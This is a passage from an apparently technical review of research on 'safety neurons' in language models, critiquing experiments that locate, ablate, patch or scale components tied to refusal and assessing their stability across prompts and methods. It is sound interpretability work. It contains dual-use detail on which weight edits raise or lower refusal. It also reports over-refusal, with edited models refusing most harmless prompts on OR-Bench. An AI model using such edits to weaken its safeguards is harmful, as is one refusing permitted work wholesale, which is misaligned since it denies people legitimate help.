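In hate and crime, intervening on the rows selected by each of the three attribution scores raised refusal to between 82 and 95 percent, while the model refused no more than 8 percent of the matched harmless prompts. IG beat LRP in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller LLaMA models, but the two methods were about even on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The rows selected by LRP and IG hardly overlapped, so neither set can be the only one that works.

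### Controls and costs

Random rows in the same layers fell far short of LRP's rows in every domain, which is good evidence that which rows are chosen matters as well as their depth. Eswar and colleagues ran this control only for LRP on LLaMA-3.1-8B, with three random draws per domain.

The control is imperfect because it matches the number of rows in each layer but not their importance for language. LRP's rows were chosen using the protective term, but the random rows were not. In the medical and legal domains, the edit removed a tenth of all rows. Removing a random tenth may well have left a model unable to write a refusal or anything else, in which case a refusal rate of 0.3 percent would reflect that damage. The results for hate and crime, where the edit removed 2 percent of rows, are more trustworthy. A better control would draw random rows from those with the same rank for language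 as LRP's rows.

Protection alone doesn't produce refusals, at any rate. The mean-activation edit included the same protective term and left perplexity at 13, yet refusal fell.

Another weakness is that they appear to have chosen settings using the same test prompts that supply the reported refusal rates, which would make the rates somewhat too high. For each score and domain, they tried 36 combinations of $\lambda$ and the number of rows and kept the one with the highest refusal rate, subject to limits on perplexity and on refusals of harmless prompts. Neighbouring settings usually came within 10 to 20 percentage points of the chosen one, so this can't explain a difference of 54 points or more in hate and crime.

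The edits increased refusals of harmless prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the original LLaMA-3.1-8B refused about 30 percent, while the versions edited by attribution refused 57 to 88 percent. Qwen3-8B refused practically all of them after LRP edits for crime or adult content. The low refusal rate on CAST's harmless prompts therefore makes the edits look more selective than they are. The edited models seem to have become more likely to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request, so the effect is hard to call specific to harm.

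The LRP edits also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. It fell from 51 percent to 29 percent after the edit for hate, to 19 percent after the edit for crime, and to zero after the edits for medical and legal requests. Eswar and colleagues attribute the total loss of accuracy to the number of rows removed, since edits based on other scores also caused it when they had to remove as many rows.

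### What the refusal result supports

The experiment removes rows that favour compliance, so it shows that LRP and IG can find components that suppress refusal on harmful prompts. It doesn't directly test whether they can find components that promote refusal, which most papers on safety neurons claim to have found. The same calculation gives rows that favour refusal a positive relevance, and it would be odd if the methods worked for only one sign, but the published results don't establish that they work for both. A direct test would remove rows that favour refusal, and Eswar and colleagues withheld material of that kind because others could misuse it.

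They treat mean activation's results as a failure because removing its top-scoring rows reduced refusals of hate requests from 48.8 to 12.4 percent, when the aim was to increase them. But removing components that refusal depends on should reduce refusals. Mean activation has no sign, so it can't separate rows that support refusal from rows that oppose it, and it was bound to do poorly at a task that needs only the latter. The fall in refusals doesn't make it a good score for refusal neurons either, since random removal also lowered the rate, to 38.4 percent. The top-scoring rows may matter for many kinds of reply, like neuron $g$ in the small model above, since removing them also lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.5 points.

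The refusal experiment compares two elaborate attribution methods, and their average, with unsigned activation and random numbers. It does not test Wanda, magnitude, SNIP, projection or the difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts. For the reasons given above, Wanda's poor results on Wikipedia text don't show how it would perform in the refusal experiment.

The experiment might also mistake compliant replies for refusals. The attribution target consists of words that open refusals, and the judge is a small classifier trained to tell refusals from compliant replies. A model that began every answer with "Unfortunately" and then helped anyway might count as refusing on both measures. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the edits also worked on SorryBench, a benchmark with 45 categories of harm that they hadn't used for calibration. After the attribution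 edits for hate and crime, the model refused 76 to 98 percent of SorryBench prompts.

That argument is weaker than it seems, because editing random rows worked almost as well on SorryBench. The random edits gave refusal rates of 78 percent for hate and 84 percent for crime, compared with 80 and 76 percent for IG and 94 and 86 percent for LRP. Success on SorryBench therefore doesn't depend much on which rows the edit removes. The same classifier also judged the SorryBench replies, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether the refusals were genuine. A better test would be to read a sample of full replies, or to use a judge that checks whether they contain harmful help.

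### Patching in the activations of a safer model

Chen and colleagues test sufficiency more directly. They use their change score to select the neurons whose activations safety training altered most, then patch those activations from the safety-trained model into the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as it generates replies. The objection about unfamiliar inputs has less force here because no activation is set to zero and every copied value comes from a working model running on the same text. A mixture of two models' activations is still somewhat unnatural.

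The researchers tested 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, and patched 20,000 neurons in each, or 5.7, 4.4 and 2.9 percent of the total respectively. A separate model gave each reply a cost, where lower means safer. It used only text, not the tested model's activations, so the costs have no built-in connection with the score that selected the neurons. The table gives average costs on BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts, and the share of the difference between the two models that patching closed.

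| Model | SFT | SFT with patched neurons | After safety training | Share of the difference closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

Chen and colleagues say that patching recovers over 90 percent of safety performance. For Gemma, that holds only if one divides −12.6 by −13.6 and ignores the model's score before patching. On HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, patching closed 71 to 82 percent of the difference. These effects are still large for such a small share of the neurons, which the revised version of the paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, also puts at about 5 percent. Perplexity on ordinary text barely changed.

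Patching also made the base models safer, though they had never been fine-tuned. On BeaverTails, it closed 63 to 67 percent of the safety gap between the base and safety-trained models.

A control experiment patched 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, and showed no effect. The effect of patching the selected neurons therefore can't be explained by their layers alone. But the change score selects the neurons that safety training altered most, so random neurons have by definition changed less. Copying their activations from one model to the other may alter almost nothing, so the control would probably have shown no effect whatever refusal depends on.

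Because the safety training only rescaled activations, copying every neuron would turn the SFT model into the safety-trained one, so the experiment amounts to restoring the largest changes first. It shows that those changes account for most of the safety gain, which wasn't guaranteed, since many small changes could have added up to more. It doesn't show that the selected neurons are involved in refusal outside this training run. A stricter control would choose random neurons and enlarge their changes until the total matched that of the selected set.

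To test necessity, one would patch every neuron except the selected 20,000 and check whether the replies stay unsafe. If patching the remaining 94 to 97 percent of neurons could also make the model safe, the selected ones would be sufficient but replaceable, like neuron $a$ in the small model.

### Strengthening the selected neurons

Chu and colleagues test the projection score, which ranks neurons by how far they push the residual stream along the refusal direction. They ran two kinds of experiment, one much more informative than the other because of how they measured the outcome.

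In one experiment, switching off up to 3 percent of neurons, starting with the highest-scoring, sharply reduced how much certain attention components in later layers add to the residual stream along the refusal direction. Switching off random neurons hardly changed this contribution.

The outcome here is measured along the same direction that defined the score. Suppose a neuron adds 3 along the refusal direction, and a later attention component copies half of that signal. Switching off the neuron lowers the component's contribution by 1.5, whether or not later parts of the model turn the signal into a refusal. Randomizing every layer after the attention components would give exactly the same result on the same text, even if the model could no longer refuse. The experiment isn't completely circular, because the attention components stayed in place and had to respond to the missing signal.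 But it shows only a connection between parts of the model, not an effect on replies. The random neurons also came from anywhere in the network, without matching for layer or write size.

The other experiment avoids the circularity. Chu and colleagues multiplied the write vectors of the top 1 percent of neurons by 1.5 and had Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, judge the replies to adversarial prompts. They also doubled the outputs of selected attention components and had the replies judged in the same way. The table gives the percentage of replies judged safe.

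| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Guanaco 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 55 | 40 | 6 | 27 | 53 | 42 |
| Neurons only | 96 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 88 | 91 | 72 |
| Attention components only | 99 | 87 | 86 | 30 | 56 | 93 | 75 |
| Both | 97 | 95 | 87 | 45 | 89 | 100 | 86 |

Strengthening the neurons alone therefore helped every model. The paper's headline result, a rise from 43.2 to 69.7 percent, comes from a harder test in which the attacker could adapt to the edited model. It reflects the best edit for each model, which always includes attention components and in some cases leaves the neurons out, so it isn't a measure of the neurons' effect. (The paper gives two different figures for Qwen3, 89 and 83 percent, and only the lower one produces the average of 69.7.)

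The difference between the two tests matters for the neurons too. The attacks in the table target the original weights, and almost any change to a model might disrupt an attack that fits it closely. Chu and colleagues didn't rerun the adaptive attack on models with only the neurons strengthened. They also didn't strengthen a random 1 percent of neurons for comparison, which would show how much of the improvement from 42 to 72 percent depends on the projection score. Eswar and colleagues' random edits raised refusal on SorryBench, so strengthening random neurons might also produce some improvement.

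Other judges' ratings support Llama Guard's verdicts. In a blind sample of 100 replies from original and edited models, a human annotator rated 68 percent of the original models' replies safe and 94 percent of the edited models'. The corresponding figures were 70 and 96 percent for Claude 4.6 Opus, and 63 and 78 percent for Llama Guard. The human annotator's rules counted incoherent or off-topic text as safe, so damage to a model could raise its safety rating. Most of the edited models remained fluent, although Llama 2's perplexity rose from 11.6 to 18.4.

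Refusals of harmless prompts that look risky rose from 34 to 41 percent on average, far less than under the row-zeroing edits, though Llama 2 refused fewer of them. But when Chu and colleagues raised the factor for neurons above 1.5 in Llama 3, with the attention components also strengthened, the share of safe replies dropped steeply. If the write vectors only carried refusal, scaling them up should not have reduced refusals, so large enough writes must disturb the layers that read them.

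## Stability across prompts and agreement between methods

Most papers that test a list of neurons by intervention compute the list only once, with one score and one set of prompts. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show whether other prompts or another score would have given a different list that works just as well.

Stability is how little a score changes when its inputs vary, such as the number of calibration prompts, the collection they come from, the kind of harm they describe, or the random seed of a training run. Agreement is how closely two scores match on the same model and prompts. Either can exist without the other. A fixed list of random numbers would be perfectly stable, and two accurate scores could disagree if they identified different stages of the same process.

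### Measuring overlap

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which for two sets is also called the Jaccard index:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(S_1,\dots,S_n)=\frac{|S_1\cap\dots\cap S_n|}{|S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n|}$$

If two sets each hold a random share $p$ of all components, their expected overlap is about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.005 when each set holds 1 percent and 0.18 when each holds 30 percent. An overlap of 0.2 is therefore forty times chance for the 1 percent sets but close to chance for the 30 percent sets.

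For ten random sets the chance level is

$$\frac{p^{10}}{1-(1-p)^{10}}$$

which is about $10^{-19}$ for sets of 1 percent. Ten random 1 percent sets of a model's 7 billion weights would almost certainly have no weight in common. Beating chance in a ten-way comparison is thus very easy, and it proves little.

A ten-way overlap is also lower than the pairwise overlaps between the same sets, because each additional set can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union. Suppose ten sets of 100 neurons share a core of 60, and the other 40 neurons in each set appear in no other set. Any two sets overlap by 60/140, or 0.43, but all ten overlap by 60/460, or 0.13, even though most of each set is stable.

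More generally, if ten sets of equal size have an overlap of $J$, the share $c$ of each set that is common to all ten can lie anywhere in the range

$$\frac{10J}{9+J}\;\le\;c\;\le\;\frac{10J}{1+9J}$$

With $J=0.29$, the common share is between 31 and 80 percent.

### Ten datasets and four methods

Li and colleagues ran the largest test of stability across prompts. For each method, they used the dataset from its original paper plus nine new samples of the same size, drawn from a public collection of harmful questions. Each dataset had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, which they count as one method, and 200 for the method of Zhao and colleagues. They then repeated the comparison after removing the components that scored highest on ordinary instructions, using the set difference that Wei and colleagues introduced. The ranges in the table cover three or four models per method and, for SNIP and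 Wanda, several thresholds.

| Method | Components selected | Overlap of ten sets | Overlap after removing components important for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rows and columns of weight matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in LoRA matrices | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

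Li and colleagues call these overlaps low to moderate. But by the formula above, a common core could still make up as much as 80 percent of each set for SNIP and 93 percent for Wanda, even at their lowest overlaps on the smaller Llama 2 model (0.29 and 0.57). Much of the spread comes from the selection threshold. Expanding the selection from the top 1 percent of weights to the top 9 percent raises the overlap on that model from 0.29 to 0.42 for SNIP and from 0.57 to 0.72 for Wanda.

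The drop in the last column is more damaging, because it reveals what the core consists of. Let $J$ be the overlap before the removal and $J'$ the overlap after it. Removing a share $a$ of the common core also removes at least that many components from the union, so

$$a\;\ge\;\frac{J-J'}{J\,(1-J')}$$

For the top 1 percent of weights in the smaller Llama 2 model, the overlap falls from 0.29 to 0.20 with SNIP and from 0.57 to 0.31 with Wanda. At least 39 percent of SNIP's core and 66 percent of Wanda's must therefore also rank in the top 1 percent on ordinary instructions. For the method of Zhao and colleagues, the figure is at least 80 percent in all four models. These bounds follow from the published overlaps, although the paper does not derive them. They support the earlier suspicion that many of the neurons Zhao and colleagues find simply have large writes on any text.

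NLSR, which looks for safety in LoRA matrices, gave an overlap of only 0.01 on Mistral. This may have little to do with safety. LoRA adds a product $BA$ of two matrices, and for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$BA=(BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

Two training runs can thus learn exactly the same change to the model even though the large entries of $A$ and $B$ are in different positions. Comparing those positions makes sense only if something, such as a common starting point, keeps the runs aligned.

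The fourth method, SafeLayer, looks for a band of middle layers. It first compares the model's internal vectors for harmful and ordinary requests, which started to separate at about the same depth in all ten datasets. It then locates the edges of the band by scaling layers up or down and counting refusals. Li and colleagues could not reproduce this step, and the upper edge moved when they changed the prompts, falling at layer 13, 16 or 28 for Llama 3. The depth at which the vectors start to separate is evidently more stable than any list of components responsible for refusing.

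### Prompt source and kind of harm

Nine of the ten datasets are samples from one collection, and their average meaning is nearly identical, which can make a score look more stable than it is. Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time for the method of Zhao and colleagues on Llama 3, always removing the components important for ordinary tasks. When they started with the original dataset and added the nine samples, the overlap seemed to settle, and the last sample lowered it by only 3.3 percent. When they reversed the order, adding the original dataset last lowered it by 23.7 percent.

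Both orders end with the same ten sets and the same overlap, but they give different impressions of convergence. A flat curve after nine samples from one source shows that the source has been sampled well enough, but a single dataset from elsewhere can still change the result. Every pair that included the original dataset had an overlap at least 0.10 lower than any pair that did not.

To vary the kind of harm directly, they built datasets that each contain one category, such as drugs or cybercrime. They used a text-embedding model to measure how similar two datasets are in meaning, then correlated this similarity with the overlap between the selected components. The correlation was 0.51 to 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda, so these methods tend to select similar weights for prompts about similar harms. It was only 0.12 to 0.28 for the method of Zhao and colleagues.

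The evidence for SNIP is weak. Five categories give only ten pairs, and its correlations on the smaller Llama 2 model had $p$-values of 0.10 to 0.13. The pairs also share datasets, so even these $p$-values are too low. Wanda's correlations were stronger, at 0.74 to 0.77. Li and colleagues suggest that the method of Zhao and colleagues relies more on patterns internal to the model. Alternatively, few neurons may remain after the general-purpose ones are removed, and many of these may score so close to the cut-off that small changes determine whether they are selected.

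Eswar and colleagues found a similar pattern with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on Qwen3-8B. They compared the top 1 percent of weight rows for different domains of harm. The rows for hate and crime overlapped by 0.445, those for medical and legal requests by 0.287, and rows from different clusters by at most 0.13. They conclude that the model organizes refusal by type of harm. But prompt wording could produce the same clusters, since hate and crime prompts probably share more vocabulary with each other than with legal questions.

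Changing the language or the medium reduces stability further. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) found that safety neurons overlapped consistently more among languages with plenty of training data than among those with little, some of which shared almost no safety neurons with other languages. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* reports 48 to 130 safety neurons for text in each of ten models, mostly in the middle layers, but only 0 to 9 for images, with no consistent location. If refusal depended on the same neurons for every kind of input, a reliable search should have found at least some of them with both text and images.

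### Two reports of high stability

*NeST* (2026) reports much higher figures. It trains a classifier to distinguish harmful from benign prompts and selects the neurons with unusually large positive weights. Across ten models, the selections from two harmful datasets overlapped by 0.90 on average, and selections from classifiers trained with different random seeds overlapped by 0.77.

Part of the difference from Li and colleagues arises because *NeST* compares sets in pairs. A pairwise overlap of 0.90 means that two sets of equal size share about 95 percent of their neurons. If the same neurons were shared in every comparison and the others each appeared in only one set, the overlap across all ten sets would be 0.65. If each neuron instead had an independent 95 percent chance of selection every time, it would be 0.59. Both values lie within Wanda's range in the table, so *NeST* may be no more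 stable across datasets than Wanda.

The design of *NeST* also contributes to this stability. Both harmful datasets cover harm in general, and *NeST* pairs them with the same benign prompts, all from a collection of reasoning questions. A neuron that responds to almost anything other than a reasoning question would therefore help the classifier with either harmful dataset. Replacing the benign prompts while keeping the harmful ones would show how much of the stability comes from the benign prompts.

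Oddly, changing the random seed alters the selection more than changing the harmful prompts does. *NeST* attributes the seed effect to neurons near the threshold and to redundant ones. A classifier with thousands of inputs can often separate the two classes in many ways, and its random starting weights influence which one it finds. If the dataset comparison used the same seed for both datasets, as seems likely, the shared starting weights could have made the two selections more alike.

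Chen and colleagues tested stability across training runs. They repeated both the supervised fine-tuning and the safety training with five random seeds, then computed the change score for each pair of models. The selected neurons overlapped by more than 95 percent, and the rank correlation was above 0.95. Patching in the activations of these neurons reduced harmful output to a similar degree in every run.

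However, the five runs used the same base model and training data, and training could only rescale activations. Every run therefore started with the same neurons at the same activity levels, and the change score tends to be higher for active neurons. The result shows that the seed matters little under these conditions, but not that other prompts or ordinary fine-tuning would lead to the same neurons.

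The same paper also suggests that a stable set of neurons need not be specific to safety. Chen and colleagues found about 15,000 neurons that ranked among the top ones for both safety training and helpfulness training. If both lists held 20,000 neurons, as elsewhere in the paper, three quarters of the safety neurons were also helpfulness neurons. Two random lists of that length in Llama 2 would share about 1,100 neurons.

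### Why Wanda looks stable

Wanda's high overlap has a simple cause in its formula. The logarithm of the score is a sum of two terms:

$$\log S_{ij}=\log|W_{ij}|+\log\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Only the second term depends on the prompts, and the first varies widely among the weights in a row. If those weights follow a normal distribution around zero, the standard deviation of $\log|W_{ij}|$ is 1.11. If a new set of prompts then changes the size of each input by about 10 percent, independently of the others, the correlation between the old and new log scores is about 0.996, even if the inputs have no lasting differences in size. With changes of 30 percent, the correlation is about 0.965.

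Summing the scores over a whole row, as Eswar and colleagues do, makes Wanda even more stable. In a row with 4,096 inputs of similar size, independent changes of 10 percent mostly cancel. The remaining change is nearly the same for every row of the matrix, so one row's total moves by only about 0.1 percent relative to another's. Language models do have a few very large inputs, which would weaken this averaging.

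SNIP also contains the weight as a factor, but its gradient varies much more between prompts because it depends on the whole reply and on every later layer. SNIP's overlap may be lower because it uses more information about the model's behaviour.

Ranking rows by the average size of their weights uses no prompts, so it is perfectly stable across them, but it was among the worst scores in Eswar and colleagues' deletion tests.

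### Stability against validity

Eswar and colleagues compared stability and validity. They computed each score on 8 short Wikipedia passages and again on 128, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B alongside the model's accuracy in the deletion test, which was 64.9 percent before any deletion. Random rankings would give an overlap of 0.18 and no rank correlation.

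| Score | Rank correlation, 8 against 128 passages | Overlap of the 30% of rows selected for deletion | Accuracy, lowest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9997 | 0.975 | 28.2% |
| Mean activation | 0.995 | 0.877 | 27.8% |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | 0.982 | 0.849 | 58.9% |
| Consensus of LRP and IG | 0.976 | 0.818 | 58.3% |
| LRP | 0.959 | 0.760 | 55.3% |

Wanda's ranking is the most stable, but the model's accuracy falls to chance when rows are chosen by Wanda score. LRP preserves most of the accuracy even though its ranking is the least stable. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the rank correlations were 0.9998 for Wanda and 0.913 for LRP, but accuracy with LRP was also close to chance.

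The association between lower stability and higher validity comes from the gap between two families of scores, so it doesn't show that unstable scores are better. It disappears within the attribution family, where IG is more stable than LRP on both models and also more valid. Eswar and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that the most stable score is the least faithful and even reduces refusal. The most stable score was Wanda, which they didn't test on refusal, and the score that reduced refusal was mean activation.

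An unstable list can still be useful. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the rows LRP selected with 8 passages and with 128 had an overlap of only 0.635. Perplexity after deletion was 1,092 with 8 passages and 830 with 128, a small difference compared with the gap between LRP and Wanda. IG's perplexity fell only from 123 to 98. The rows that moved in or out of the list must have been about equally dispensable.

Changing the source of the text had a larger effect on IG. When Eswar and colleagues computed the score on web pages instead of Wikipedia, the overlap with the original list was 0.77, but perplexity rose from 98 to 206. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, so some increase was to be expected.

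All of these comparisons use base models and ordinary text, and they measure overlap among the rows that a score ranks as unimportant. Claims about refusal depend on the rows ranked most important and on harmful prompts. The comparison provides a counterexample, which is enough to prove that stability does not imply validity. It doesn't measure how stable LRP or IG would be in finding the most important rows for refusal.

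### Different methods, different rows

The two attribution methods, LRP and IG, agree fairly well on ordinary text. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the 30 percent of rows that each ranks lowest overlap by about 0.5, and the rank correlation over all rows is 0.65. Both correlate negatively with Wanda, at −0.43 for LRP and −0.58 for IG. Eswar and colleagues infer that the two families of methods capture different structure. Some of the disagreement must come from depth, because Wanda's totals rise towards the last layers while LRP and IG give more weight to early and middle ones. Correlations within each layer would show how much disagreement remains without this depth effect.

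LRP and IG show almost no agreement on refusal. The Jaccard index between their top 1 percent of rows was only 0.03 to 0.06 in all four models and all five domains of harm, though this is still six to twelve times the chance level of 0.005. Eswar and colleagues describe it as 3 to 6 shared rows out of every 100, but the Jaccard index divides by the union of the two lists, so 6 to 11 percent of each list also appears in the other.

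Deleting either list still made the models refuse more. The top rows also differ in depth between methods. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, 44 percent of LRP's top rows for hate are in the last third of the layers, while 40 percent of IG's are in the first third.

The LRP lists are probably not mostly noise, even though each list rests on only 64 pairs of prompts. On Qwen3-8B, the LRP lists for hate and crime overlapped by 0.445 although they came from different prompts, and pure noise would not produce that much overlap. The LRP and IG lists for the same hate prompts overlapped by 0.049, so for this model, changing the method altered the list far more than changing the domain from hate to crime. Comparing each method's lists from two halves of the same prompts would show whether the IG list is also more than noise.

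### Is there one set of refusal neurons?

There are currently three explanations for why two lists of neurons that barely overlap both work. Refusal may have redundant mechanisms, it may use several directions in the residual stream, or safety may have no dedicated location in the model.

Eswar and colleagues favour redundancy as an explanation, meaning that deleting any of many different sets of rows is enough to produce refusal. This is true of their edits, but it doesn't mean the model contains backup mechanisms. The deleted rows promote helpful answers. If one group of these rows could stand in for another, then after deleting only the first, the second would keep the model compliant and refusals would not rise.

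Suppose instead that the model refuses when its evidence of harm exceeds the combined push towards compliance from two groups. If the evidence is 5 and each group's push is 3, the model complies because 6 is more than 5. Deleting either group leaves 3 against 5, so the model refuses. The two edits have the same effect because compliance needs both groups, and neither is a backup for the other. Two edits could also have the same effect if early rows feed late rows in a single chain, since cutting either end breaks it. The different depths of the LRP and IG lists are consistent with such a chain.

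Deleting both lists of neurons together would help to show whether one list acts through the other or each affects refusal independently. If one acts through the other, deleting the second list should add little to the effect of deleting the first, whereas independent effects should add up, at least until the model refuses everything.

The evidence for backups is better among neurons that promote refusal. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* searches in several rounds, and later rounds find neurons whose effect the dominant ones had hidden. In Qwen2.5-VL, successive rounds confirmed 76, 22 and 7 neurons. A method that searches once would miss the neurons found in later rounds, and two slightly different methods could pick different members of the same group.

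The second explanation begins with the residual stream. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) looked for cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every combination

$$\lambda_1b_1+\dots+\lambda_kb_k,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

of $k$ basis directions at right angles to each other, and every direction in it should strengthen refusal. The paper found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

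This could explain why a score depends on its prompts. Suppose one neuron writes 2 along $b_1$ and another writes 2 along $b_2$. If one set of prompts gives a refusal direction of $b_1$, projection assigns the neurons 2 and 0. If another set gives an equal mixture of $b_1$ and $b_2$, both neurons score about 1.4. A difference of averages yields only one direction from each set of prompts, so it can miss neurons that write along the others.

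A cone is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it may seem. Suppose the later layers read refusal from a single direction $u$. Five directions at right angles to each other can each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45, with $u$. Adding any of them would strengthen refusal even though the model uses only $u$. But Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether refusal depends on the directions in the cone, and each of these five would account for only a fifth of the signal along $u$. Their result therefore suggests that the model uses more than one direction. Nobody has compared the directions that the LRP and IG neurons write to, so the result doesn't show that each method found neurons for a different direction.

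The third and most sceptical explanation comes from *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether safety training changes the weights along directions specific to safety. According to Li and colleagues, it finds that the directions most affected by this training amplify safe and useful behaviour equally. It also finds that harmful and ordinary prompts activate overlapping regions, with no clear sign of a subspace that serves only safety.

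The stable cores that Li and colleagues found consist largely of components that also matter for ordinary text. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) similarly reports that, across two models and seven languages, 91 to 95 percent of the neurons active on benign tasks were also active on safety-critical ones. That comparison records only which neurons are active, so the same neurons could still respond at different strengths, as Chen and colleagues propose for safety and helpfulness.

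An intervention can affect refusal more than other behaviour even when the two share a location. The patching by Chen and colleagues, for example, made replies much safer but barely changed perplexity. This is evidence against the claim that refusal can't be influenced separately at all, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that no set of neurons serves only refusal.

The evidence is strongest against a unique set of safety neurons, because nearly disjoint lists have similar effects. It is also fairly strong against a set used only for safety, because much of each stable core also serves ordinary text. It is still unclear whether the remaining neurons are backups, links in a chain or small contributors to a sum, and the answer matters for protecting refusal during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues note that the published results on freezing safety components conflict. Zhao and colleagues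 and SafeLayer report that freezing preserves safety, while Wei and colleagues found little protection. If other neurons can take over, a frozen set may remain intact while further training teaches the model to bypass it. A direct test would be to freeze LRP's rows in one copy of the model, IG's rows in another and both in a third, then fine-tune all three on the same data.

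## What else can produce a high score

Many neurons that score highly on refusals also matter for ordinary text, so the scores probably measure more than refusal. A neuron can rank highly because it is active on every prompt, has large weights, responds to harmful topics, promotes stock refusal phrases or sits late in the network. Zeroing such a neuron can damage the model, which can seem to confirm the ranking. Ablation can also miss a neuron that matters if other components make up for its loss.

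### Constant and very large activations

A score that multiplies activations by weights, without a comparison to harmless prompts, will rank a neuron highly if it is always very active. Ablation doesn't always expose this mistake, because removing a large constant contribution can itself do damage. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) selects neurons for 16 concepts and measures how much the model's loss rises when they are removed. The loss rose less when the selection left out neurons that are large only because of their position, which the paper attributes to ablation having a bigger effect on larger neurons.

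Massive activations are the extreme case. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as a handful of coordinates in the residual stream that reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size and have nearly the same value for every input. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), they act as fixed but important biases. A neuron that writes a massive activation has a very large write size on every prompt.

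Subtracting the average on harmless prompts removes the constant part of a neuron's value, but a small relative change in a huge value can still produce a high score. A neuron that averages 1,000 on harmless prompts and 1,010 on harmful ones has a difference of 10, twice that of a neuron that goes from 0 to 5. Dividing each difference by the neuron's standard deviation helps if the huge value also fluctuates a lot.

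Gradient-based scores have the same weakness. For a weight in the down matrix, with $y_i$ the block's output $i$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=a_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}$$

so SNIP contains the activation $a_j$ as a factor. *Less is MoE* (2026) examined the 12 hidden units with the highest Fisher scores, which use squared gradients, and found that they were also extreme activation outliers. It warns against treating the two measures as independent evidence.

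Massive activations also distort comparisons between directions. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that a single coordinate holds 59 percent of the residual stream's variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. About 5 percent of pairs of random directions with the same pattern of variance as the stream had a cosine above 0.995 in Qwen and above 0.90 in Llama. A cosine of 0.9 between two refusal directions would therefore mean little in these models.

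Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation first fixes this. It raised the effective number of dimensions from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. Llama's outlier appears in the text of the request but not at the tokens just before the reply, so a direction averaged over the whole request is more vulnerable to it than one taken from the last token.

### Large weights

Wanda and write size both multiply an activation by a weight. Large weights and large activations often have a common cause, so these scores can count the same outlier twice. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to the weights of one layer's normalization and feed-forward block. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that outliers in activations, weights and attention are related rather than independent.

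A difference between harmful and harmless prompts doesn't remove the weight from Wanda, but a ratio does:

$$\frac{S_{ij}^{\text{harmful}}}{S_{ij}^{\text{harmless}}}=\frac{\lVert X_j^{\text{harmful}}\rVert_2}{\lVert X_j^{\text{harmless}}\rVert_2}$$

Suppose a score multiplies a weight by the size of its input. A weight of 2 has input sizes of 10 on harmful prompts and 9.5 on harmless ones, and a weight of 0.1 has input sizes of 10 and 4. Subtracting the harmless score from the harmful score gives 1.0 for the large weight and 0.6 for the small one, so the large weight ranks higher even though its input barely changes between harmful and harmless prompts. Dividing the scores instead gives 1.05 and 2.5, which reverses the ranking. However, the weight cancels out in the division, so the ratio depends only on the input activations and is the same for every weight with the same input.

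A simpler check is to rank the components by weight alone and report how much that list overlaps with the refusal list. Random controls should also match the selected neurons in write size, which does not change under the rescaling that distorts raw activations.

In some models, the weights don't give a component's true write to the residual stream. The OLMo 2 and 3 models normalize each block's output before adding it to the stream. Reblitz-Richardson found that skipping this step when calculating attention heads' writes overstated them about threefold. Comparing the sum of all contributions with the actual change in the stream catches the error, provided the check rejects totals that are too large as well as too small.

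### Harmful subject matter

Suppose a neuron's activation rises by $\alpha$ when a request is harmful and by $\beta$ when the model is going to refuse it. Researchers usually compare harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmless prompts that it answers, which gives

$$\Delta a=\alpha+\beta$$

A neuron that only detects weapons or drugs, with $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=0$, then gets the same score as a neuron that only tracks refusal, with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=4$. Comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmful prompts gives $\beta$ alone. Harmless prompts that the model refuses provide a second estimate of $\beta$.

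*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual mixture-of-experts model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests most clearly in its middle layers. The change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal was nearly at right angles to the direction that separates the two kinds of request, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. A neuron that scores highly for detecting harm in that model may contribute almost nothing to refusal.

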